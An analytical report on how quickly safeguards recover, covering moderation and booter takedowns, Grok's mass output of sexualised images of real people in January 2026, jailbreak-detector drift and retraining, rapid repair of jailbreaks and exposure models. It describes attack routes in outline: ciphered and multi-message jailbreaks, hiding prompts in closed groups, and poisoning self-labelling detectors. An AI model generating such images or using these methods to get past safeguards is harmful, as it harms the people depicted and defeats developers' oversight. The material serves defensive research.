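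More recent evidence comes from the UK, where the media regulator, Ofcom, asked for faster reviews. It had found illegal hate and terrorist content persisting on some of the largest platforms (Ofcom, 2026). In October, X (formerly Twitter) reported that it had met the targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly. Ofcom remained seriously concerned about how effectively X removes that content, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). A moderator can review a report within minutes and still wrongly leave the post up, so faster reviews do not necessarily reduce exposure to illegal content.

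Pressure to remove content quickly can also lead platforms to remove the wrong content. FRA found that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

### Suspended users have to recover too

People who spread banned content also need time to recover from a suspension. They have to open new accounts and win back followers, and the platform can suspend the new accounts before the followers return.

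Twitter began suspending supporters of the Islamic State in periodic waves in late 2014. Berger and Perez followed an English-speaking network of these supporters from June to October 2015. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Program on Extremism, 2016), their report, found that suspensions kept the network's size and reach flat. An outsider could usually find fewer than 1,000 of the network's accounts. Users whom Twitter repeatedly suspended lost most of their reach, which suggests that they could replace an account much faster than they could rebuild an audience.

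When accounts were suspended mattered as well as how many. Government Technology's *Twitter's Anti-Terror Efforts Making an Impact, Study Shows* quotes Berger as saying that large waves of suspensions, such as the one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, dramatically reduced the Islamic State's presence. Routine suspensions then "hold the network flat in between these events." In flow-kick terms, the large waves shrank the network and the routine suspensions kept it from growing back.

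The decline continued. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017) examined 845,646 tweets by 1,782 English-language accounts that supported the Islamic State, starting in February 2016. It links the fall in activity to Twitter's policies, including content removal, but describes the pattern as complex and nonlinear. Maura Conway and colleagues also found that Twitter suspended Islamic State accounts much faster than those of other jihadist groups. Many supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging service, and the decline on Twitter does not show how much of their activity moved there.

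### Two waves against attacks for hire

Takedowns of *booters* are a better test of whether a second round works as well as the first. Booters are websites that rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game.

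Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of seizures in which police in several countries took over booters' web addresses and redirected visitors to a warning page. Some of the researchers had helped to monitor and rank booters before the seizures, and they used the warning page to count visitors.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 December 2022 | 5 May 2023 |
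| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on DDoS attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

The first wave of seizures took out about half of all working booters, and 23 of the 48 seized sites never came back. Those that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits, even though most used nearly the same address. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new services replaced much of the lost supply.

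Even the first wave of takedowns may have reduced attacks less than the table suggests, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

The second wave may have done so little for several reasons. It was much smaller, and it mostly hit operators who had already chosen to carry on after the first wave, since nine of the 11 booters had lost an address before. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. A similar selection may have occurred on the Great Barrier Reef, where corals that survived one heatwave withstood the next better. The booter operators had also had practice, and they brought their sites back sooner after buying a new address.

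The police also acted more slowly than the market recovered. The waves came 20 weeks apart, but attacks took at most six weeks to recover, so the market had at least 14 weeks at full strength before the next wave. The previous major takedown was four years earlier, in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary drop in attack traffic after that takedown too. Monthly seizures might keep the market down, but each one requires evidence, court papers and cooperation between countries, while a new web address takes a few hours to set up.

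Continuous pressure on customers may be more effective than occasional seizures of booter websites. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. The Islamic State's network might similarly have regrown without routine suspensions.

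Repeated action can also change attitudes, which attack counts don't measure. Users of a large hacking forum once treated booters as legal or too minor to interest the police. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023, users more often described booters as illegal and risky.

### Grok's images in January 2026

A hash can block a known video but not a picture that an AI system has just made. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

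The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 9 January, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The Center based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center also counted images of men and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear.

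X first responded on 3 January by warning users that they could lose their accounts for creating illegal images, but it announced no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Suspending users one by one could hardly keep up with 190 images a minute.

On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let anyone make images for free. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

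On 14 January, X announced broader restrictions that it said would stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Ofcom (2026) called this a welcome development but continued its investigation. Within days, TechSpot reported The Verge's finding that such edits were still possible in the UK, one of the countries where X had said it would block them.

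The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), although the reporters often said that the person was vulnerable or had not agreed. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, and Reuters could not tell whether anything had changed.

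The restrictions did make strangers less likely to come across the images, because Grok's public account no longer produced them in such large numbers. But the tests concerned what users could still obtain by asking, and by that measure the safeguard was far from recovered. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the images WIRED had found. In October, Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok.

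This was not a race that any developer would have lost. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. The users who got around the restrictions often needed no new technique, because each restriction left another route open. (How developers respond to jailbreaks that do require one is the subject of a later section.)

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the company chose to leave Grok without safeguards because it put speed, edginess and market value first. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. EU law requires X to publish a yearly assessment of its service's risks. None of its three reports so far mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of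 child abuse images as a low risk.

Regulators have been slower still. An EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect at the start of December 2026, eleven months after the surge. The European Commission began its own investigation of X on 26 January and had not closed it by 3 December.

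## How quickly do jailbreak detectors go out of date?

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that a jailbreak detector trained on data from early 2023 missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Regular retraining prevented almost all of this increase, because the jailbreaks in use changed slowly. But even the retrained detector missed most jailbreaks of two kinds that were absent from its training data.

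### Misses and false alarms

A jailbreak detector is a classifier that scores each prompt, and the developer blocks or reviews any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, as it does with an oversight team's alerts. A detector's catch rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags.

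Most prompts are harmless, so a detector with a low false alarm rate still flags many of them. Suppose a chatbot gets a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 9,990 harmless prompts, about ten for every jailbreak. If reviewers spend a minute on each flagged prompt, checking them all takes 23 people a full working day. At 0.1%, four or five people can do it.

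Many detectors catch few jailbreaks at low false-alarm rates. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use signals from inside the model, on four open-weight models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the best combination of detector and model caught 74% of jailbreaks on average. At 1%, no combination caught more than 42%. Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how many jailbreaks a detector catches. One detector caught 11% of one family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and the whole family when it flagged 7.6%.

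Developers can also misjudge the false alarm rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues used tidy example prompts to set thresholds for 5% false alarms, one detector's rate on real users' prompts was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. A detector may therefore go out of date when users start asking for new things, even if jailbreaks stay the same.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Researchers need dated prompts to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing websites. The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate daily use, because AI companies keep their users' prompts private.

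The simulation is based on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. Using 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers estimated the daily net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) of 76 jailbreaks. They then drew ten jailbreaks a day. Half the time, they imitated a novice, who picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who follows trends and picks in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. If the only two jailbreaks were one with 200 votes that gained 2 today and one with 50 votes that gained 8, the novice would pick the first 80% of the time and the experienced user would pick the second 80% of the time.

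All of these jailbreaks are universal, so the researchers could attach a different harmful request to almost every copy. This kept a detector from succeeding by memorising the requests.

A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the rise was steady, its catch rate fell below 99% after about six weeks but stayed above 95% for about eight months. How soon a detector needs replacing therefore depends on the standard it has to meet, much as a filter's recovery time does.

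The simulation may make jailbreaks look easier to keep up with than they are. It uses the same few texts about 40 times each, so a detector that has learned one copy has largely learned the rest. Real users probably vary the wording more. On the other hand, each jailbreak enters the simulation only on the day it peaked on the website, which makes new arrivals more sudden than they really were.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

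*Drift* is gradual change in the attacks in use, which makes a detector trained on older attacks less accurate. Having people label new prompts every week to retrain the detector is far too expensive for a service with millions of users, so Piet and colleagues use the detector's own labels instead. Each week, the detector classifies the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers add these prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, retrain the detector on everything collected so far, and use the new version the following week.

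After a first month of human labels, this worked as well as having people label everything. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period with either method, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It worked because each week's new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to recognise nearly all of them.

The method did much worse when people had labelled only the first week of data. In that case, the detector could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so the comparison uses higher rates.

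| Retraining after one week of human labels | Caught with the detector's own labels, 1% false alarms | Caught with the detector's own labels, 0.3% false alarms | Caught with new human labels, 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every week | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 96.7% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, retraining the detector weekly on its own labels improved it less than half as much as human labels did, and retraining it monthly or every two months barely improved it. At a rate of 1%, all three schedules did worse than not retraining it.

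With human labels, however, even updating the detector every two months kept the catch rate at 99.6%. The jailbreaks were therefore changing slowly enough for two-monthly updates, and the problem was wrong labels. A detector trained on too little data mislabels more examples, and retraining it on those labels reinforces its mistakes.

Monthly retraining was enough when the first human labels covered a month of data. In the last month of the data, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a 0.1% false alarm rate, whether it was retrained weekly or monthly, while the detector that was never retrained caught 94.5%. Piet and colleagues report this comparison only for the last month, and they ran most of their experiments once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

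Cheaper versions of the method worked less well. When the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly less than with no retraining. A detector a third of the size improved only from 93.5% to 94.6% when retrained on its own labels, though it reached 99.7% with human labels.

### How long jailbreaks stay in use

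A detector update is more useful if the jailbreaks it covers stay in use longer. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) groups 1,405 jailbreak prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, into 131 families by wording. The 11 largest families circulated for 68 to 280 days, with an average of about 210. Small families, which made up about nine in ten, lasted 42 days on average. A few large families were still spreading shortly before the collection ended, so their true lifetimes may be longer.

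If a detector's developer retrains it every 30 days, a new jailbreak circulates for 15 days on average before the next update. That is 36% of the lifetime of a typical small family of jailbreaks and 7% of the lifetime of a large one. Weekly retraining reduces these shares to 8% and 2%. The calculation assumes that the update works and that people use a jailbreak equally often throughout its life. If they use it most while it is new, as happens with harmful posts, more of the damage comes before the update.

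Some jailbreaks also circulate out of defenders' sight. One family spent 109 days on Discord, a chat service with closed groups, before it reached prompt-sharing websites. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only public websites would have missed it for more than three months.

Changes to the chatbot itself can abruptly stop a jailbreak from working. Shen and colleagues tried prompts from the 11 large families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On average, the prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. Minor rewording made some of them work again, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Piet and colleagues recommend a separate detector partly because developers can retrain it every week, whereas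 a large model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

The two studies share data, so they are not independent evidence of slow change. Piet and colleagues took their 900 or so forum and website jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues. Piet's team relabelled that collection because many entries weren't reusable jailbreaks. Some of the long-lived families may therefore contain prompts that a general-purpose detector would not need to catch.

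*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), a larger study, examined more than 2 million chatbot conversations. Users' jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time. This gives some separate support for slow drift, but jailbreaks can change in wording without becoming more complex. The study also used a crude definition of a successful jailbreak, counting any conversation in which both the user and the chatbot produced toxic text.

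### When a new kind of attack appears

Retraining a detector on its own labels can make it worse at catching a new jailbreak that it mostly misses. Suppose people send 1,000 copies of a new jailbreak in a week. If the detector catches 970, retraining adds 970 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, and the next version will probably catch nearly all copies. If it catches only 100, it may have passed a tipping point, because retraining adds 900 jailbreaks labelled as harmless and the next version may let even more through.

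Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on jailbreaks generated automatically by two programs, AutoDAN and GCG. None of these jailbreaks were in the training data. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks and 14% of the GCG jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer from the chatbot.

The researchers also built a monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request, combines it with each of ten other harmful requests, and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the harmful GCG prompts.

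On the 2023 jailbreaks, the monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector. At 1% false alarms, it caught 95.9% of those that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts, while the detector caught 99.8% of all attempts. The monitor also acts only after the chatbot has answered, so it can't prevent the first harm. Its main use is to shorten the detection lag, after which staff can add the new jailbreak to the detector's training data. (How well a detector can learn from a few such examples is a question for the next section.)

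Other detectors have failed in the same way. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 unsafe requests to LlamaGuard, a widely used detector from Meta, and it caught 72. When they disguised the same requests in three ways it had not been trained on, it caught 50, 20 and 12. This loss had nothing to do with the detector's age, so a detector can be out of date on the day it is released.

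Standard tests tend to hide this weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on prompts from 18 collections. The standard test used new prompts from the same collections. In that test, a detector based on Llama-3.1-8B had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested on that, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four models, the standard test overstated performance by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. One reason is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise each collection's style.

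### Noticing that something is new

Yang and colleagues built a detector that flags prompts that differ from its training data and then learns from them. It flagged 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in their tests and usually needed only two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

This method fails when harmful prompts look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on new kinds of misinformation, written in plain language. On two of these topics, the detector never updated because it detected nothing unusual.

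Several prompts together may reveal a new attack method that a single prompt would not. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method and raises an alarm when no single method explains the recent ones. A version that considers only the latest prompts detected 46% of unfamiliar methods. One that uses the whole history detected 65%, but prompts from an earlier attack can still affect its decisions. Adding either version to an existing detector flagged another 7 to 10% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded.

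Recent figures from a commercial detector suggest that new threats can arrive faster than staff can handle them. Ming and colleagues describe a detector made by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of them work. Between April and June 2026, the detector needed updates for 15 new threats, at least five a month. Staff could previously handle only three or four a month by hand, so a backlog would have built up. An automated system handled 14 of the 15, and in the cases described in detail it took 16 to 24 hours per threat instead of 40 to 90. These times start when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out most of the detection lag.

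For six of these threats, Ming and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Out of 100, the version from the end of March scored between 22 and 84, and the version with all six updates scored between 96 and 99. The researchers chose threats that had already got past the detector, so the low scores show how badly it did where it was weakest, not how much its overall performance declined.

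An update against one attack can weaken a detector against others. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped 200 of one detector's 1,600 comparison examples for examples of a single jailbreak family. On one model, this raised the detector's catch rate for that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On another model, the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%, and the detector also caught less of the target family. Sangfor's system avoids most of this loss by retraining from scratch on examples of every threat so far, and it tests each new version on the earlier threats before release.

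### Attackers who adapt

The encouraging results from 2023 assume that attackers ignore the detector. Piet and colleagues state this assumption, and they study only single-message jailbreaks written by people. Attacks spread over several messages, which Sangfor's automated system doesn't yet handle either, could change at a different speed. An attacker with a current AI model could presumably also produce new variants much faster than hobbyists did in 2023.

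Attackers who study a defence can do much better. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which attackers who adapted to their targets got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Regular updates may not solve this problem. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that earlier methods either kept up with drift or resisted attackers who adapt, but not both.

Attackers can also poison a detector that learns from its own labels. Someone who can get a few harmful prompts past it could send many similar ones, so that the next update treats them as harmless. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat before retraining begins, partly to make such poisoning harder. Each confirmation takes about two hours of staff time.

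## Can developers close jailbreaks before the next wave?

A developer can retrain a separate filter against a known jailbreak in about a day, but retraining the model itself can take months. If every fix took one day and a new jailbreak appeared once a month on average, at least one jailbreak would be unfixed 3% of the time. If one appeared every two days, the figure would be 39%. Developers publish little about how often jailbreaks appear or how long fixes take. A jailbreak that nobody notices also stays open, no matter how quickly the developer could fix it.

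### From first use to confirmed fix

Claude Fable 5 is one of the few models with public dates for a jailbreak repair. Anthropic suspended it on 12 June 2026, so nobody could use the Amazon researchers' technique on it while the company worked on a fix. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for about two weeks, and the new classifier was ready by the time the export controls ended on 30 June.

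The repair therefore took at most 18 days. It may have taken much less, because Anthropic doesn't say when it finished the classifier, and its talks with the government took up part of those 18 days.

Making a filter accurate takes longer than making it strict. Fable 5 came out with a deliberately broad filter for dangerous biology, which also blocked many harmless questions. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice. Waiting for a more accurate filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. A developer facing a new jailbreak can make the same choice, blocking too much at first and refining the filter later. To make wrongly blocked requests less disruptive, Anthropic passes whatever the new cybersecurity classifier blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer.

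Developers can update a filter in hours, but the other steps in closing a jailbreak can take longer. Sangfor's automated system, described in the previous section, usually needed 16 to 24 hours to update a detector once staff had confirmed a threat. Changing the main model is slower, and Piet and colleagues say its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can also take any length of time to notice a jailbreak. One family circulated on Discord for 109 days before it reached public websites.

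### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* proposed relying on quick repairs instead of a perfect filter, after attackers had publicly broken several promising defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues tested whether a defender who has seen one successful jailbreak can block others like it.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies. One writes the harmful request in a cipher, for example, and another leads the conversation towards a forbidden topic over several messages. The defender saw one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, each in the style of the example but with a different harmful request. The defence learned from the examples, the variants and a set of harmless prompts. They tested it on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies, such as Morse code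 in place of a simpler cipher.

They compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the filter | Adjusts the filter itself | Best on both tests |
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the jailbreaks | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Simple classifier | Learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on altered jailbreaks |
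| Examples for the filter | The filter sees the five most similar known jailbreaks with each prompt | Lost less of its effect on altered jailbreaks |
| Added instructions | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Sometimes better on altered jailbreaks, but gained little from more variants |

Retraining the filter cut the jailbreak success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. Most of this reduction depended on the variants. Without them, an average of 12% of jailbreaks across the two tests succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

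All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, and the retrained filter had the smallest. But they measured refusals on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied the harmless training examples, and they concede that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection. The increase could be larger for other kinds of requests. Fable 5's new classifier, for instance, flags more harmless coding work than the old one did.

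Peng and colleagues don't think rapid response is enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage. It works better if an attacker needs many answers over a long period. It also helps if people try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, because the developer then has a chance to see it early.

The experiment measures how many examples a defender needs, not how many hours the repair takes. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. The attackers didn't adapt to the defence, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design jailbreaks to exploit its weaknesses.

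Later work gives more evidence that such repairs are fast than that they are complete. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes instructions for a chatbot that guards an account. Other players try to break in by *prompt injection*, sending text that gets the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Players can read every attack on their own account and change their instructions.

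Defenders changed their instructions a median of 2.9 hours after a successful attack. Attacks of the same family still succeeded 22% of the time after the change, down from 52%. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, but it was 24.5 percentage points larger than the drop for other defenders. The defenders were amateurs rewording instructions for models from 2023 and early 2024, so a company that retrains a filter should do better.

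Updates can also do harm. Tehabsim and colleagues found in experiments that training a detector on one family of jailbreaks can make it miss more of the others.

### How much of the time does some jailbreak work?

Suppose new jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate λ, and each works for *D* days before the developer fixes it. *D* includes the time before anyone notices. A jailbreak works today if it appeared within the last *D* days. An average of λ*D* jailbreaks appear in that time, and the chance that none do is *e*^(−λ*D*). At least one therefore works for a share

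1 − *e*^(−λ*D*)

of the time.

A new jailbreak often appears before the developer has fixed the last one, so the periods in which they work overlap. In the same model, an unbroken period in which at least one jailbreak works lasts (*e*^(λ*D*) − 1)/λ on average. The middle two columns of the table assume that each fix takes 5 days.

| New jailbreaks, on average | Share of time at least one works | Average unbroken period | Repair time needed to keep the share under 5% |
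|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 15% | 5.4 days | 37 hours |
| One every ten days | 39% | 6.5 days | 12 hours |
| One every two days | 92% | 22 days | 2.5 hours |

The chance that the developer fixes a jailbreak before the next one appears is also *e*^(−λ*D*). If a repair takes five days, that chance is 85% when jailbreaks come once a month, 61% when they come every ten days and 8% when they come every two days. A new jailbreak during the repair only prolongs the exposure, whereas in the δ-shock model a new shock during recovery destroys the safeguard.

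If repair times vary, the formula still holds with the mean as *D*. A developer might fix nine jailbreaks out of ten in one day each and need 41 days for the tenth. The mean is 5 days, so with one new jailbreak every ten days, some jailbreak works 39% of the time. Using the median of one day would give 10%. In software patching too, a few very slow repairs account for much of the exposure.

The formula also assumes that staff can work on any number of jailbreaks at once. If a team fixes them one at a time, each takes five days of work, and a new one appears every ten days, at least one is open 50% of the time. If a new one appears every two days, the backlog keeps growing.

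When jailbreaks arrive in waves, the periods in which they remain unfixed overlap more, so the system is exposed for a smaller share of the time if the team can fix them in parallel. If two arrive together every 20 days on average, instead of one every ten days, the share falls from 39% to 22%. A team that fixes them one at a time doesn't get this benefit, because the second has to wait until the first is fixed.

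### How often do universal jailbreaks appear?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a universal jailbreak. In an early test of its filters with 183 active participants, Anthropic required a jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires one prompt that gets answers to five biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The non-profit research group FAR.AI is less strict, counting a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

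A public challenge in February 2025 gives a rough idea of the rate under heavy attack. Over a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with Claude, trying to get it to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics across eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

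One success in a week is weak evidence of the long-run rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from one success every 30 hours to one every 40 weeks. If each repair took 5 days, some jailbreak would work 98% of the time at the faster rate and 2% of the time at the slower one. Most models also don't have hundreds of people competing for a prize to break them every week.

Another approach is to measure how long experts need to find a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In one comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. If experts spent the same total time searching, they would find new jailbreaks about 40 times less often. But 7 hours is about one working day, so if the next ones took no longer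 to find, one expert could find several before a developer who needs 5 days for a repair had fixed the first.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests covered newer models, using software that combines known jailbreak techniques into new attacks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by its random method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every field cost $58, and one that worked for cyberattacks cost $24.

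These prices are for an attacker without much skill. For some models, expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some kinds of attack, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses that it didn't test for.

FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found in the weaker models belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Some of the techniques came from public forums and code collections that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. Fixing newly reported jailbreaks faster wouldn't have closed these gaps, because the weaker models' developers had not yet deployed the existing defences. Grok's image restrictions in January 2026 failed for a similar reason.

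### What developers promise

Anthropic's clearest promise covers only the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming how severe the jailbreak is. Its June proposal sets no deadline for completing the fix, and no deadlines at all for less severe jailbreaks. Because the promise applies only after confirmation, it also doesn't limit the time Anthropic takes to notice and assess a jailbreak.

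Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, so it objected to the suspension of Fable 5 over what it considered a minor case. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

If a developer following a rule of that kind withdraws a model after each jailbreak, restores it 5 days later and then has 10 days on average before the next one, the model is offline a third of the time. If each repair takes 18 days, the longest that Fable 5's can have taken, the model is offline 64% of the time. It would be offline far less if only universal jailbreaks led to suspension, so the downtime depends heavily on how developers and governments grade severity.

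OpenAI pays people who report universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the number of jailbreaks found or how long repairs took. Participants also sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. Outsiders therefore can't use the programme to work out how often OpenAI's safeguards fail or how quickly it repairs them.

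Government testers also help developers fix jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher describes finding attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reporting them, and working with the companies to fix them. This lets both companies learn of some jailbreaks before an attacker uses them, which shortens the detection lag.

There is a good case for keeping jailbreaks confidential until a fix is ready. In Tensor Trust, Chen and colleagues found that when an attack broke a player's defences, the player reused it against someone else within a week 10% of the time. The rate was only 0.03% for comparable attacks that had circulated at the same time but never reached the player. In 23% of successful break-ins of the main type, the attacker had received the text from someone else before first using it. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether reports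 that describe the technique but don't quote the full attack would help defenders without spreading the attack.

Keeping a jailbreak secret has its own risk, because someone else may discover it. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers can obtain it. The low score makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it could become wrong without anyone at the company knowing. Confidentiality can also leave other developers unaware that their models have the same weakness.

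### Repair time in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their safety case includes the developer's repair time in an estimate of risk.

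Their model treats safeguards as a way of adding work. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year and *H* the harm from each success. A person who works on an attempt for time *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is then

*a*·*H*·∫ *p*(*t*)·*f*(*t*) d*t*.

If a project needs 100 answers from the assistant and a novice can use ten a day, the project takes 10 days without safeguards. Suppose testers find that getting past the safeguards for all 100 answers takes another 60 days. The novice then needs 70 days to reach the chance of success that would otherwise take 10. The safeguards lower the risk because anyone who gives up sooner doesn't reach that chance of success.

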